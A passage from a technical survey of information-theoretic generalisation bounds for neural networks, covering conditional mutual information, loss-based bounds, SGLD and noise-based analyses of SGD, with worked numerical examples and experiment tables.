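I(W;S) = I(W;supersample) + CMI.

The first term contains the digits that made I(W;S) infinite for the threshold classifier. Conditioning on the supersample removes it.

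### A ceiling of n log 2

The n coin flips contain only n log 2 nats, so CMI cannot exceed this amount, however large d is. At this maximum, the bound is √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. CMI bounds are always finite, and only in that sense are they "always non-vacuous", as Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) call them in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*. The bound falls below 1 when CMI is below n/2 nats, or 72% of the maximum. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, CMI must be at most 0.005 nats per example, which is 250 nats in total for CIFAR-10.

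When the training loss is zero, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a sharper result: the expected population loss is at most CMI/(n log 2). This bound equals 1 when CMI is at its maximum of n log 2, and is informative whenever CMI is lower. It follows that a learner with zero training error and a population error of ε must have a CMI of at least εn log 2. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues fitted all its training images and mislabelled 14.25% of the test images. If that run was typical, its CMI was at least 4,900 nats, and the square-root bound was at least 0.44. With random labels, the error is about 90%, so CMI is at least about 90% of its maximum.

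These are lower limits, and the actual CMI of a large network may be much closer to the maximum of n log 2. The coin flips for 50,000 pairs would take up less than 0.1% of the storage in Inception's weights. With a fixed random seed, CMI is exactly at the maximum if each of the 2^n ways of picking S from the supersample leads to a different weight vector, even if only the last digit differs. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that CMI can be nearly maximal even with one parameter. Their deliberately contrived algorithm stores the entire training set in the low-order digits of a threshold, where it barely affects the predictions.

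Having many parameters can produce the same result without any such trick. Take the Gaussian mean problem with a true mean of zero, and suppose the observer computes the inner product of W with a candidate example. A training example makes up 1/n of the average, so its inner product with W is about d/n, while a ghost example's is about zero. In both cases the other examples add noise with a standard deviation of about √(d/n), so a training example stands out by about √(d/n) standard deviations. With 33 parameters per example, as in Inception, that is 5.7 standard deviations, and the observer can read almost every coin flip separately. Yet the model has hardly overfitted in relative terms, because the gap, 2d/n, is only about 2/n of the population loss, which is close to d.

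This calculation is for a sample average and doesn't measure any neural network's CMI. But gradient descent also builds a network's weights by adding contributions from individual examples, so a similar effect is plausible.

### Thresholds

Conditioning on the supersample works well for the threshold classifier. Suppose that some threshold labels every input correctly, and sort the supersample's inputs with label 1. The algorithm returns the smallest of these that is in the training set. This is the smallest overall with probability 1/2, the second smallest with probability about 1/4, the third with probability about 1/8, and so on. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the entropy of this choice is below 2 log 2, or 1.39 nats, for every distribution and every n. The zero-training-loss bound is then at most 2/n. For continuous inputs, the true expected error is at most about 1/n, so the bound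 is of the right order.

I(W;S) is infinite for this algorithm, and a better choice of threshold would not fully solve the problem. *Learners that Use Little Information* considers inputs that are whole numbers from 1 to N, and learners that always return a threshold and make no training errors. For every such learner, it constructs a distribution on which I(W;S) is at least of order (log log N)/n². The proof uses training sets made up of n − 2 copies of the input 1, an input i labelled 0, and a larger input j labelled 1. The learner must place its threshold between i and j. An induction on the size of the domain shows that one can fix either i or j so that varying the other produces on the order of log N different thresholds. If the varying input is equally likely to take any of the corresponding values, the threshold reveals which one was in the training set, which gives about log log N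 nats of information. The factor 1/n² is the approximate chance of drawing a training set of this form. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removed this factor by using the fact that a learner should ignore the order of its examples to reveal little about them.

The lower bound grows without limit as N goes to infinity, but it is small in practice. For 64-bit inputs, log log N is about 3.8, so, ignoring constants, the theorem implies only that a learner must reveal at least a few nats.

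The original theorem left open whether a learner could do better by making some training errors or by returning something other than a threshold. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved a related result without either restriction. For any algorithm that learns thresholds on a line, there is a distribution, perfectly labelled by some threshold, for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large. Yet on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses this theorem to show that learners with suitably bounded KL divergence exist only for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time, and it is infinite for thresholds on an unbounded domain.

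Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that larger classes, including neural networks, contain thresholds, so the negative results for I(W;S) extend to them. These results concern worst-case distributions, and the difficulty comes from not knowing where the inputs lie. *Learners that Use Little Information* shows that a learner that knows the input distribution can learn any class of VC dimension V with information of order V log n. The supersample helps the observer in a similar way, by narrowing the possible inputs to 2n points.

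### VC classes and compression

The threshold result is a special case of a theorem by Steinke and Zakynthinou. Every class with a finite VC dimension V (1 for thresholds) has a learner that minimises the training error and has a CMI of at most V log n + 2. For a fixed supersample, only 2n inputs matter, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class can label them in at most e²n^V ways. A learner that breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the models returns at most one model for each labelling, so its CMI is at most the logarithm of e²n^V, which is V log n + 2.

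For V = 10 and n = 10,000, CMI is at most 94 nats, compared with a maximum of 6,931, and the square-root bound is 0.137. In the realisable setting, where some model in the class makes no errors, this learner has zero training error and the sharper bound limits its population error to 1.4%. Much of this advantage remains when the training loss is low but not zero, because the population loss is at most twice the training loss plus 3·CMI/n. With a training loss of 1%, that limit is 4.8%, compared with 14.7% from the square-root bound.

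The result adds nothing for overparameterised networks. If a network can fit arbitrary labels on n images, then V is at least n, and V log n is above the n log 2 ceiling. The proof also relies on a consistency property, which requires the learner to return the same model when trained with extra examples that agree with that model's predictions. Gradient descent would not normally satisfy this, since the extra examples change the gradients.

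Other conditions limit CMI regardless of the size of the class. If k of the training examples determine W, CMI is at most k log(2n), because W contains no more information than the choice of those k examples from the 2n. A support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it, can meet this condition in a space of any dimension. With 20 such points, 10,000 training examples and no training errors, its expected population error is at most 2.9%. CMI is also at most δn under total-variation stability, which means that replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ. This condition does not imply a limit on I(W;S).

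CMI can shrink towards zero as the training set grows. Suppose each input is a string of 20 random bits and the label is the parity of an unknown subset of them. With 40 examples, there is almost always only one subset that fits, so a learner that fits the data returns the same answer from nearly any training set, and its CMI is below 0.0001 nats. An overparameterised network differs because many solutions fit its training data.

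### Combining and varying the two ideas

Lu and colleagues review a bound that combines the individual-sample and supersample methods. It measures how much information W contains about one coin flip U_i, given only pair i. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is the average of √(2·I(W;U_i | pair i)), which is never larger than the ordinary CMI bound. The table compares the information quantities for the sample average and for the threshold classifier with continuous inputs.

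| Information in W about | Gaussian sample average, nats | Threshold classifier, nats |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | infinite | infinite |
| One training example | about d/(2n) | infinite |
| All coin flips, given the supersample | n log 2 | below 1.39 |
| One coin flip, given its pair | about d/(4n) if d is far below n; near log 2 if d is far above n | below 1.39/n on average |

Only the last quantity is small for both algorithms, and for the sample average it is small only when d is well below n. In the overparameterised case, this quantity also approaches its upper limit, for the reason given in the inner-product calculation.

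The leave-one-out version uses a supersample of only n + 1 examples. The algorithm trains on all but one, chosen at random, and the observer must guess which one is missing. If U now denotes the missing example's position, the bound is ((n + 1)/n)·√(I(W;U | supersample)/2). Computing the information for a given supersample involves n + 1 possible training sets instead of 2^n, but the bound can be much looser. Lu and colleagues show this with biased coin flips, where W is the fraction of heads and the loss is squared error. Someone who knows all n + 1 flips can tell from W whether the missing one was a head or a tail, however large n is. With a 40% chance of heads, the bound therefore approaches 0.58 as n grows, although the true gap is 0.48/n.

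In May 2026, Lu and colleagues unified these constructions in one framework. Their supersample has n + m examples in k equal blocks, and a random choice within each block decides which examples to leave out, m in total. The framework gives the leave-one-out bound when m = k = 1 and the bound for single coin flips when m = k = n. As m goes to infinity, there are so many ghost examples that recognising the training examples becomes as hard as reconstructing them. In that limit, for a bounded loss and a finite set of possible weights, the framework gives the input-output bound when k = 1 and the individual-sample bound when k = n.

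Intermediate settings can give tighter bounds than any of the older ones. For the mean of one-dimensional Gaussian data, leaving out n/2 examples in n/2 blocks gave a tighter bound than either the individual-sample or the single-flip version. Lu and colleagues also tightened the bounds by showing the observer only one example from the supersample at a time. With this change, the leave-one-out bound does shrink with n in the coin-flip problem. However, finding the best m and k is intractable in general. The learners in these comparisons were also simple, returning either a single number or one of two candidate values. Lu and colleagues still regard estimating the information for models with many weights as an obstacle to using such bounds in practice.

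## Measuring information in predictions and losses instead of weights

The weights W can reveal which examples trained a model even when the model does about equally well on new ones, as in the Gaussian mean problem with many more coordinates than examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between the model's loss on the ghost sample and its loss on the training set, so the weights affect the gap only through those losses.

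The proof of the CMI bound therefore still works if the observer sees the losses instead of the weights. Given the supersample, the weights determine the network's predictions, the predictions determine the losses, and the two losses in a pair determine their difference. By the data-processing inequality, none of these steps can add information about the coin flips. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound has the same form at every stage:

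|E[L(W) − L(W,S)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2·I(V_i;U_i | supersample)),

where V_i is what the observer sees for pair i and U_i is that pair's coin flip.

### Predictions, losses and loss differences

*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) takes V_i to be the network's two predictions and calls the resulting quantity functional CMI. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) uses the two losses instead. Steinke and Zakynthinou had already defined evaluated CMI for all 2n losses together, and Hellström and Durisi applied it to one pair at a time. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) uses only the difference Δ_i between the two losses. It also proves a version that does not condition on the supersample, with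 √(2·I(Δ_i;U_i)) in place of each term. I(Δ_i;U_i) is never larger than the corresponding information conditioned on the supersample.

| What the observer sees for one pair | Size, for ten classes and 0–1 loss |
|---|---|
| Weights | d numbers |
| Two predicted labels | 100 possible combinations |
| Two losses | 4 possible combinations |
| One loss difference | 3 possible values |

The estimation problem no longer depends on the parameter count d. For the loss difference, it requires only the probabilities of three values under each result of a coin flip. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved for estimating large amounts of information is not a problem here, because a single coin flip holds at most 0.693 nats. Xu and Raginsky had preferred I(W;S) to the information in the losses because it was easier to evaluate, but with a supersample and a 0–1 loss, the information in the losses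 is easier to evaluate. A larger network can still have a larger bound, but only if its losses reveal more about the coin flips.

Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that weight-based bounds include information in unused weights, even though this information does not affect generalisation. Bounds based on losses exclude it, so they would not grow with d in the version of the Gaussian problem where only the first coordinate matters.

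Measuring information in losses instead of predictions helps only with three or more classes. Suppose a network labels a certain kind of cat picture "dog" if the picture was in the training set and "fox" if it was not. Its predictions reveal whether the picture was in the training set, but its losses do not, because both labels are wrong. With two classes, anyone who knows the true labels can work out the predictions from the losses, so both contain the same information.

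The observer must see the network's behaviour on both the training and the ghost examples. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises its training examples and gives the same answer to everything else. Its predictions on the ghost examples therefore reveal nothing, even though the algorithm's generalisation gap can be large. Predictions on the training examples alone can reveal too much, because comparing them with the labels in the supersample can show which examples they belong to.

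The bound also applies to groups of pairs, but Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that it is always tightest for single pairs, which are also the easiest to compute.

The method works best when the loss takes few values. If the loss is a real number and the training algorithm is deterministic, each of the 2^n ways of splitting a fixed supersample will usually produce a slightly different loss, whose exact value identifies the split. The information about each coin flip is then log 2, as it was for the weights. Experiments therefore usually measure classification error, even though the networks train on a smoother loss.

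### An example with 0–1 loss

Suppose a network mislabels 2% of its training examples and 9% of new ones. Suppose also that all examples are equally hard and that errors on the two examples in a pair are independent. Knowing the supersample then makes no difference to the information. Let Δ be the loss on the second example minus the loss on the first. If the coin lands heads, the first example goes into the training set, and Δ is +1 when the network gets the training example right and the ghost example wrong. This has probability 0.98 × 0.09 = 0.0882. The reverse has probability 0.02 × 0.91 = 0.0182. Multiplying by 1/2 for the coin gives the joint probabilities:

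| Coin flip | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (trains on the first example) | 0.0091 | 0.4468 | 0.0441 |
| Tails (trains on the second example) | 0.0441 | 0.4468 | 0.0091 |

The observer learns nothing from a difference of zero, since it is equally likely under heads and tails. The two losses differ in 10.6% of pairs, and in 83% of those the misclassified example is the ghost one. An observer who is 83% sure of a coin flip has 0.458 nats of uncertainty left out of 0.693. The information is therefore 0.106 × (0.693 − 0.458) = 0.025 nats, and the square-root bound is √(2 × 0.025) = 0.22, compared with a true gap of 0.07.

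This bound is especially loose when a network is right about almost everything, because the two losses in a pair then rarely differ. If r is the proportion of pairs in which they differ, the information is roughly gap²/(2r), so the bound is roughly gap/√r, which is much larger than the gap when r is small.

Hellström and Durisi derived a bound that works better at low error rates. It limits the KL divergence between two biased coins to at most the average information per flip. One coin lands heads with probability equal to the training loss, and the other with probability halfway between the training and population losses. In the example, the population error is therefore at most 11.7%, and the gap at most 0.097. The table below repeats the calculation for two other pairs of error rates.

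| Training error | Test error | True gap | Information per flip, nats | Square-root bound | Binary KL bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.35 | 0.121 |
| 2% | 9% | 0.07 | 0.025 | 0.22 | 0.097 |
| 20% | 27% | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.099 |

In the first row, one can recover the gap exactly. A network with no training errors can misclassify only the ghost example in a pair, so a mistake reveals the coin flip completely, while a pair without a mistake reveals nothing about it. The information per flip is therefore the test error times log 2. Wang and Mao proved that, for any algorithm with zero training error under 0–1 loss, the expected gap equals the average of I(Δ_i;U_i)/log 2.

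### Experiments on deep networks

Harutyunyan and colleagues computed the prediction-based bound for networks that they trained with a fixed random seed. Weight-based bounds are infinite or vacuous for such deterministic training. Their first network had four convolutional layers and about 200,000 parameters, and learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in the MNIST dataset. They used training sets of 75, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 images. For each size, they drew five supersamples and trained on 30 random splits of each. The bound was below 1 even with 75 images. They then made every layer four times wider, which raised the parameter count to about 3 million, or 750 per example for the largest training set. The results hardly changed, and the generalisation gap with 4,000 images was about 1%.

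They also tested ResNet-50, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They continued its training on part of CIFAR-10, using 40 splits of one supersample for each training-set size. With 20,000 training images, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. The bound was also about three times the gap with 1,000 and 5,000 images. These results are for adapting a network that already recognised images, which is an easier case than training from scratch.

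To compare their bound with a weight-based one, they switched to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to every gradient descent step. After one pass through 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the generalisation gap was about 0.02, the prediction-based bound about 0.1 and the weight-based bound about 0.45. On MNIST, the weight-based bound was tighter for the first 12 passes, then became very large while the prediction-based bound stayed close to the gap. Early in training, the prediction-based bound was large although the gap was extremely small.

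Hellström and Durisi suggest that estimation error may be part of the reason. In a few dozen runs, losses and coin flips can appear related by chance. Information estimates cannot fall below zero to offset this, so they tend to be too high, especially when the true information is low. The experiments also used very few supersamples, so the results are estimates of the bounds rather than guarantees.

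Later studies used the same networks and datasets, which makes the methods easier to compare:

| Bound | Training runs per setting (MNIST; CIFAR-10) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, square-root form (2021) | 150; 40 | Gap 5%, bound 16% on CIFAR-10 with n = 20,000 |
| Losses, binary KL form (2022) | 150; 80 | Much tighter than the square-root form on both datasets |
| Single losses plus a sharpness term (2023) | 150; 80 | Much tighter than the binary KL form on both datasets |

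The last row is another bound by Wang and Mao. It uses the information that the loss on one example gives about whether that example was in the training set. The sharpness term measures how much the loss on a training example varies between trained networks. This term is zero if the network always gets its training examples right, and can be small if the network keeps making the same mistakes.

Hellström and Durisi also repeated the MNIST experiment with random labels. Whether half or all of the labels could be replaced, the networks still reached zero or nearly zero training error. The loss-based bounds rose with the test error and estimated it reasonably well. Classical measures had failed on random labels, and earlier information-theoretic and PAC-Bayes bounds had been vacuous for them.

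### Later improvements

*Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (Wang and Mao, 2024) explains that the square-root bound is too loose because its proof allows every loss difference to be as large as 1, when most are zero. Wang and Mao replace √(2I) with √(2(r + gap)·I), where r is the average squared loss difference. For 0–1 loss, r is the proportion of pairs in which the losses differ. The gap appears on both sides of the inequality, so they solve for it. In the example with error rates of 2% and 9%, this reduces the bound from 0.22 to 0.102. If r and the gap shrink as n grows, the new bound shrinks faster than the old one.

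The same paper replaces mutual information with measures of dependence built on other f-divergences, the family that includes the KL divergence. One such divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. It is never larger than the KL divergence, but the formula that uses it has larger constants. In the example, it gives a bound of 0.091, compared with a true gap of 0.07. Squared-Hellinger bounds were also the tightest in Wang and Mao's experiments with the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but the sharpness bound was tighter on a simple two-class problem with a linear classifier.

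A cruder method bounds the information in a loss by the loss's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its value, and so does not require estimating dependence. Wang and Mao used this in 2023 to show that, with zero training error, the information a single loss gives about training set membership is on average at most the entropy of a coin flip whose probability of heads is half the test error. For a test error of 9%, this limit is 0.184 nats, while the actual information is 0.032 nats if all examples are equally hard.

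*Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended exact results to any bounded loss, without requiring zero training error. The paper converts losses into binary variables and compares the training and population losses using a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. A simple construction shows how this can give an exact result. A loss of 0.3, for example, is replaced with a random bit that equals 1 with probability 0.3, which leaves average losses unchanged. The bit's information about whether an example was in the training set is then exactly the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two coins whose probabilities of heads are the expected training and population losses. For losses of 0.02 and 0.09, this is 0.0127 nats. The population loss can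 be calculated from this number and the training loss, provided that the population loss is the larger of the two.

### The held-out-data objection

Measuring any of these bounds requires 2n labelled examples, half of which the network does not train on. Someone who has those extra examples can run the trained network on them and measure its test error. This takes one training run, whereas the experiments above needed between 40 and 150 for each setting. Harutyunyan and colleagues estimated the true gap this way, from the ghost examples. When the training error is zero and the loss is 0–1, the information is exactly the test error multiplied by log 2, so we learn nothing more by measuring it than by measuring the test error.

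The measured bounds also do not predict in advance which architecture will generalise, because calculating them requires training the network and evaluating it on new examples. Hellström and Durisi varied the width, depth and learning rate of the MNIST network, and their bounds correctly identified the best and worst value of each. They suggest that such bounds could eventually guide network design. But a quantity calculated from losses on new examples should track the test error, so these results are weak evidence that the bounds explain why one design works better than another.

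One reply is that the bounds connect generalisation with privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. For the network with error rates of 2% and 9%, an attacker who sees both losses in a pair can bet that a misclassified example is the ghost one, and guess at random when the losses agree. The attacker will be right 53.5% of the time, which is one half plus half the gap between the error rates. A proof that no attacker can do much better than chance therefore also proves that the gap is small. Steinke and Zakynthinou derive CMI bounds from differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one training example can affect an algorithm's output.

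However, a small generalisation gap does not guarantee privacy. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite successful attacks on models that generalise well. Some of these attacks used only the models' predictions. Attackers who also have the weights can do better, as expected from the data-processing inequality.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend this connection in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* by choosing n training examples at random from N candidates, without pairing them. For a loss between 0 and 1 and ρ = n/N, they show that the expected gap is at most √(I/(2ρ(1 − ρ))), where I is the average information that the loss on one candidate gives about whether it was in the training set. When half the candidates are in the training set, the bound is again √(2I). They stress that the gap can be small even when the whole model carries a lot of information about its training set.

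Factual recall in language models shows why it matters where information is measured. Suppose a model must recognise arbitrary facts that no general rule could predict, and that true claims are rare among the plausible ones. To accept every true claim and at most 1% of the false ones, the model must store at least log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats per fact. A bound based on the weights would count all of this information, while a bound based on losses stays small if the losses on training and new examples are similar.

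Another reply to the objection is that one can sometimes bound the information mathematically, without held-out data. For a class of VC dimension V and n > V, Harutyunyan and colleagues show that the predictions of any algorithm carry at most the larger of (V + 1) log 2 and V log(2en/V) nats about the coin flips. The result of Steinke and Zakynthinou for weights required a specially chosen learner. Their contrived algorithm stores the training set in the low-order digits of a threshold. With 10,000 examples, its weights can carry nearly all 6,931 nats of the coin flips, but its predictions carry at most 10.9, which gives a bound of 0.047. Hellström and Durisi prove a similar result for more than two classes. For ensembles, in which several models vote, the information in the combined prediction is at most the sum of the information in the members' predictions if the members' random choices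 are independent.

Like the earlier VC result for weights, these limits are vacuous for a network that can fit arbitrary labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a bound for deterministic algorithms that does not depend on the VC dimension. Let β be the root-mean-square change in a network's output on a training example when a fresh example replaces it in the training set. If the network has c outputs and the loss changes no faster than they do, the expected gap is at most 2√2·c^(1/4)·√β. The proof adds noise to the predictions, but the algorithm itself does not. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, but guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 for a network with ten outputs requires β below 0.0004, so replacing a training example must barely change the network's output on it. An overparameterised network that can fit an unusual example only by training on it is unlikely to be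 this stable.

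## Adding noise to training or to its analysis

Gaussian noise of known size makes I(W;S) finite and allows an upper bound on it to be calculated from the training procedure. The noise can be added during training, as in SGLD, or only in the analysis of ordinary SGD. Adding it during training tends to make the network worse, while adding it only in the analysis leaves the network unchanged but adds an error term to the generalisation bound. Both the drop in performance and the error term can depend on d even when I(W;S) does not.

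### The limit for one noisy step

SGLD came from Bayesian inference, where, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note, the noise helps the algorithm explore the space of weights. Each step has the form

W_t = W_{t−1} − η·g_t + ξ_t,

where η is the step size, g_t is the gradient on a batch of training examples, and ξ_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. In this section σ² always means this variance, and L on its own means the greatest length a gradient can have.

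Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bounded the information that the final weights contain about the training set S by bounding the information in the whole training path W_1, …, W_T. The path includes the final weights, so by the data-processing inequality it contains at least as much information about S. The chain rule then splits the path's information into a sum over the T steps, where each term is the information W_t contains about the batch used at step t, given W_{t−1}. This requires the choice of batches to be independent of the weights.

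Given W_{t−1}, the information in one step is the entropy of W_t minus the entropy of the noise. The gradient part of the step has squared length at most η²L², and the noise has expected squared length dσ², so the two together have at most η²L² + dσ². Among all distributions with a given expected squared length, a Gaussian with equal variance in every coordinate has the largest entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves at most

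(d/2) log(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)) ≤ η²L²/(2σ²),

where the inequality holds because log(1 + x) is never more than x. Over T steps the information is at most Tη²L²/(2σ²), so for a loss between 0 and 1 the expected gap is at most (ηL/(2σ))·√(T/n). The loss need not be convex, and the result also covers an algorithm that returns an average of the weights along the path.

### Where the parameter count hides

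The last expression does not contain d. The table shows the limit on the information when the gradient part of a step has length at most 0.1 and σ = 0.01. The networks range in size up to the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues.

| Parameters d | Limit per step, nats | Typical length of the noise | Greatest length of the gradient part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 34.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
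| 10,000 | 49.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,649,402 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 0.1 |

The limit levels off at 50 nats because each new parameter adds noise. In the last row, the noise moves the weights 128 times as far as the gradient can. If we fixed the total noise energy dσ² at E, the limit would be (d/2) log(1 + η²L²/E), which grows in proportion to d. Pensia and colleagues found the same growth for a version of SGD with noise drawn from a ball whose radius is the step size. Their limit is d·log(1 + L) nats per step, or 0.693 nats per parameter when L = 1.

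Gradients can also get longer as a network grows. If every coordinate of the gradient keeps a typical size g, then L² is about dg², and the limit for a step is again proportional to d. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* that the largest possible gradient of a deep network is enormous or even infinite, which makes any bound containing L vacuous.

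The nats from each step add up. With 50,000 training examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 allows 1,000 nats in total, and the Inception-sized network in the table reaches that total in 20 steps. Spreading 1,000 nats over 50,000 steps would require σ = 0.5, and the noise in each weight would then typically be five times as large as the whole gradient part at every step. A decreasing step size greatly reduces the total. In a common schedule for SGLD, η is c/t at step t and the noise variance equals η, so the total is at most (cL²/2)(log T + 1) nats. For c = 1 and 100 passes through 50,000 examples, one at a time, this is 8.2·L² nats. The bound on the gap is then 0.09 if L = 10 and 0.91 if L = 100.

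For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues also calculated how much the noise harms training. Their bound on the extra training loss includes the term dσ²/(2η), so the parameter count d reappears. With the best noise and step size, and in the limit of large T, the excess population loss is at most 2√(GLR)·(d/n)^(1/4), where G is the greatest distance from the starting weights to the best fit and R is the loss's sub-Gaussian constant. With G = L = 1 and R = 1/2, this bound is 1.41 when there are as many parameters as examples, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 40,000 examples per parameter.

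The Gaussian mean problem, in which the learner returns a noisy average of n points in d dimensions, shows the same trade-off exactly. With noise of variance τ² = d/n in each coordinate, the information is (d/2) log(1 + 1/d), which is close to 1/2 nat for any large d. But this noise adds dτ² = d²/n to the population loss. Without noise, the average exceeds the best possible loss by only d/n. For d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the noise adds 100 to a loss that was within 0.1 of the optimum. To add no more than d/n to the loss, the noise must have a variance of at most 1/n in each coordinate, and the information is then at least 0.35 nats per coordinate.

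Unequal noise can do much better if some directions do not affect the loss. Suppose the loss depends only on the first coordinate, and we add noise of variance 1/n to that coordinate and very large noise to all the others. The total information falls to just over 0.35 nats, and the population loss rises by only 1/n. This works because we know which coordinate affects the loss. Most later improvements for neural networks are attempts to learn something similar during or after training.

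### Predicting the next step

Pensia and colleagues' bound treats the gradient at each step as completely unpredictable, although most of it can be predicted from the rest of the training set. Bu and colleagues took a first step toward correcting this by applying their individual-sample bound to SGLD. When training uses one example at a time, each example directly affects the weights only once per pass. Counting each example only at that step improved the earlier bound by a factor of √(log n).

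Negrea and colleagues used the predictability of the training steps. Their method measures how far the algorithm's behaviour departs from a reference distribution, as in a PAC-Bayes bound, but the reference can depend on all the training examples except one and on which examples are in each batch. When a batch includes the held-out example, the reference replaces its gradient with the average gradient of the others. The real next step and the predicted one are Gaussians with the same variance σ² and different centres, so their KL divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ². With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, the held-out example appears in one step out of 500. The prediction is exact in all the other steps, so they add nothing to the bound.

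The gradient incoherence replaces L and measures how far the held-out example's gradient differs from the average of the rest. In experiments on several image datasets, its square was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the gradient. It can still grow with d because it adds up the differences in all the coordinates, and in the Gaussian mean problem its square is about 4d. Negrea and colleagues warn that the settings with the tightest bounds, which combine a small learning rate with relatively strong noise, make it hard to reach a very low training error.

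Even with a good prediction, the bound keeps growing as training continues, partly because it sums over the whole path. The user sees only the final weights, and later noise partly hides what earlier steps revealed. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) accounts for this with a decay factor. The bound also grows because it counts the same fact against the reference repeatedly. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* for Langevin dynamics, the version of SGLD that uses the full training set at every step.

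Their reference is given the supersample and every coin flip except one, so the only unknown is which of two examples belongs to the training set. It predicts each step using a weighted average of the two examples' gradients. After each step, the average shifts towards whichever example better accounts for the actual change in the network's parameters. Once the training example is identified, the predictions are exact and the bound stops growing. The table gives the results at the end of training, all in terms of classification error.

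| Network and data | Training error | True gap | Bound of Negrea and colleagues | Bound of Haghifam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 4.3% | 0.9% | 68% | 45% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.6% | 0.55% | 21% | 17% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 8.0% | 3.7% | 83% | 48% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 9.4% | 32.9% | 4,113% | 72% |

The improvement is greatest on CIFAR-10, where the network overfitted badly. Its gradients on the two candidates differed so much that the reference could identify the training example almost without error after about 600 steps. On MNIST the convolutional network generalised well, its gradients on the two candidates were nearly alike, and the reference did only slightly better than guessing. The bound therefore kept growing and ended at 30 times the true gap, compared with about twice the gap on CIFAR-10. These were good results for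 2020, but the bounds are loosest, relative to the true gap, for the networks whose good performance most needs explaining.

### Imaginary noise for ordinary SGD

Most networks train without added noise, and the path argument then gives an infinite bound. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, moved the noise into the proof. They imagine a second path next to the real one. At each step, the imaginary path makes the same gradient move as the real path and then adds Gaussian noise. The gradients come from the real weights, so training itself does not change, and the imaginary path ends at the trained weights plus accumulated noise. This noisy endpoint is a surrogate for the trained network. The two are related by

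gap of W = gap of the surrogate + (rise in training loss − rise in population loss),

where both rises are those that the noise causes. The input-output bound applies to the surrogate, and the bracket is the price of the substitution. The price is small if the network sits in a flat part of the loss surface, where noise hardly affects the loss, so it is known as the flatness penalty.

The noise in SGLD raises the training loss, and the user must choose σ before training. If the noise is added only in the analysis, the bound holds for every fixed σ at once, so an analyst can look for the best value afterwards. More noise reduces the information but increases the penalty.

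The information part of the bound depends on two quantities along the path: the variance of the batch gradients around the gradient of the population loss, and how much the population gradient changes when noise moves the weights. If the loss has curvature at most μ in every direction, the noise from one step can change the loss by up to μσ²d/2 on average, and over T steps the penalty can reach the order of μσ²dT. Neu and colleagues acknowledge this direct dependence on d. For a fixed d and a single pass through the data, their bound shrinks as 1/√n with batches of about √n examples. With small batches it shrinks as n^(−1/3), but only if the step size is of order 1/n, which is much smaller than usual.

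They also acknowledge that the bound improves with larger batches, because averaging over more examples reduces gradient variance, whereas in practice models trained with large batches often generalise worse. The analysis also does not explain why SGD should find flat regions.

Neu and colleagues prove a version in which the noise can have any covariance, and so can be larger in some directions than in others, provided that the covariance is the same for every training run. This version applies to any algorithm and does not depend on the path the weights take during training. The information term depends only on the distance between the final weights from two independent training sets, measured in units of the noise. Large differences between runs therefore add little to this term if they lie along directions where we can add a lot of noise without changing the loss much. The same remedy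 worked when only one coordinate of the Gaussian mean counted. However, *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) gives convex problems on which Gaussian surrogates fail.

### Gradient variance and the Hessian trace

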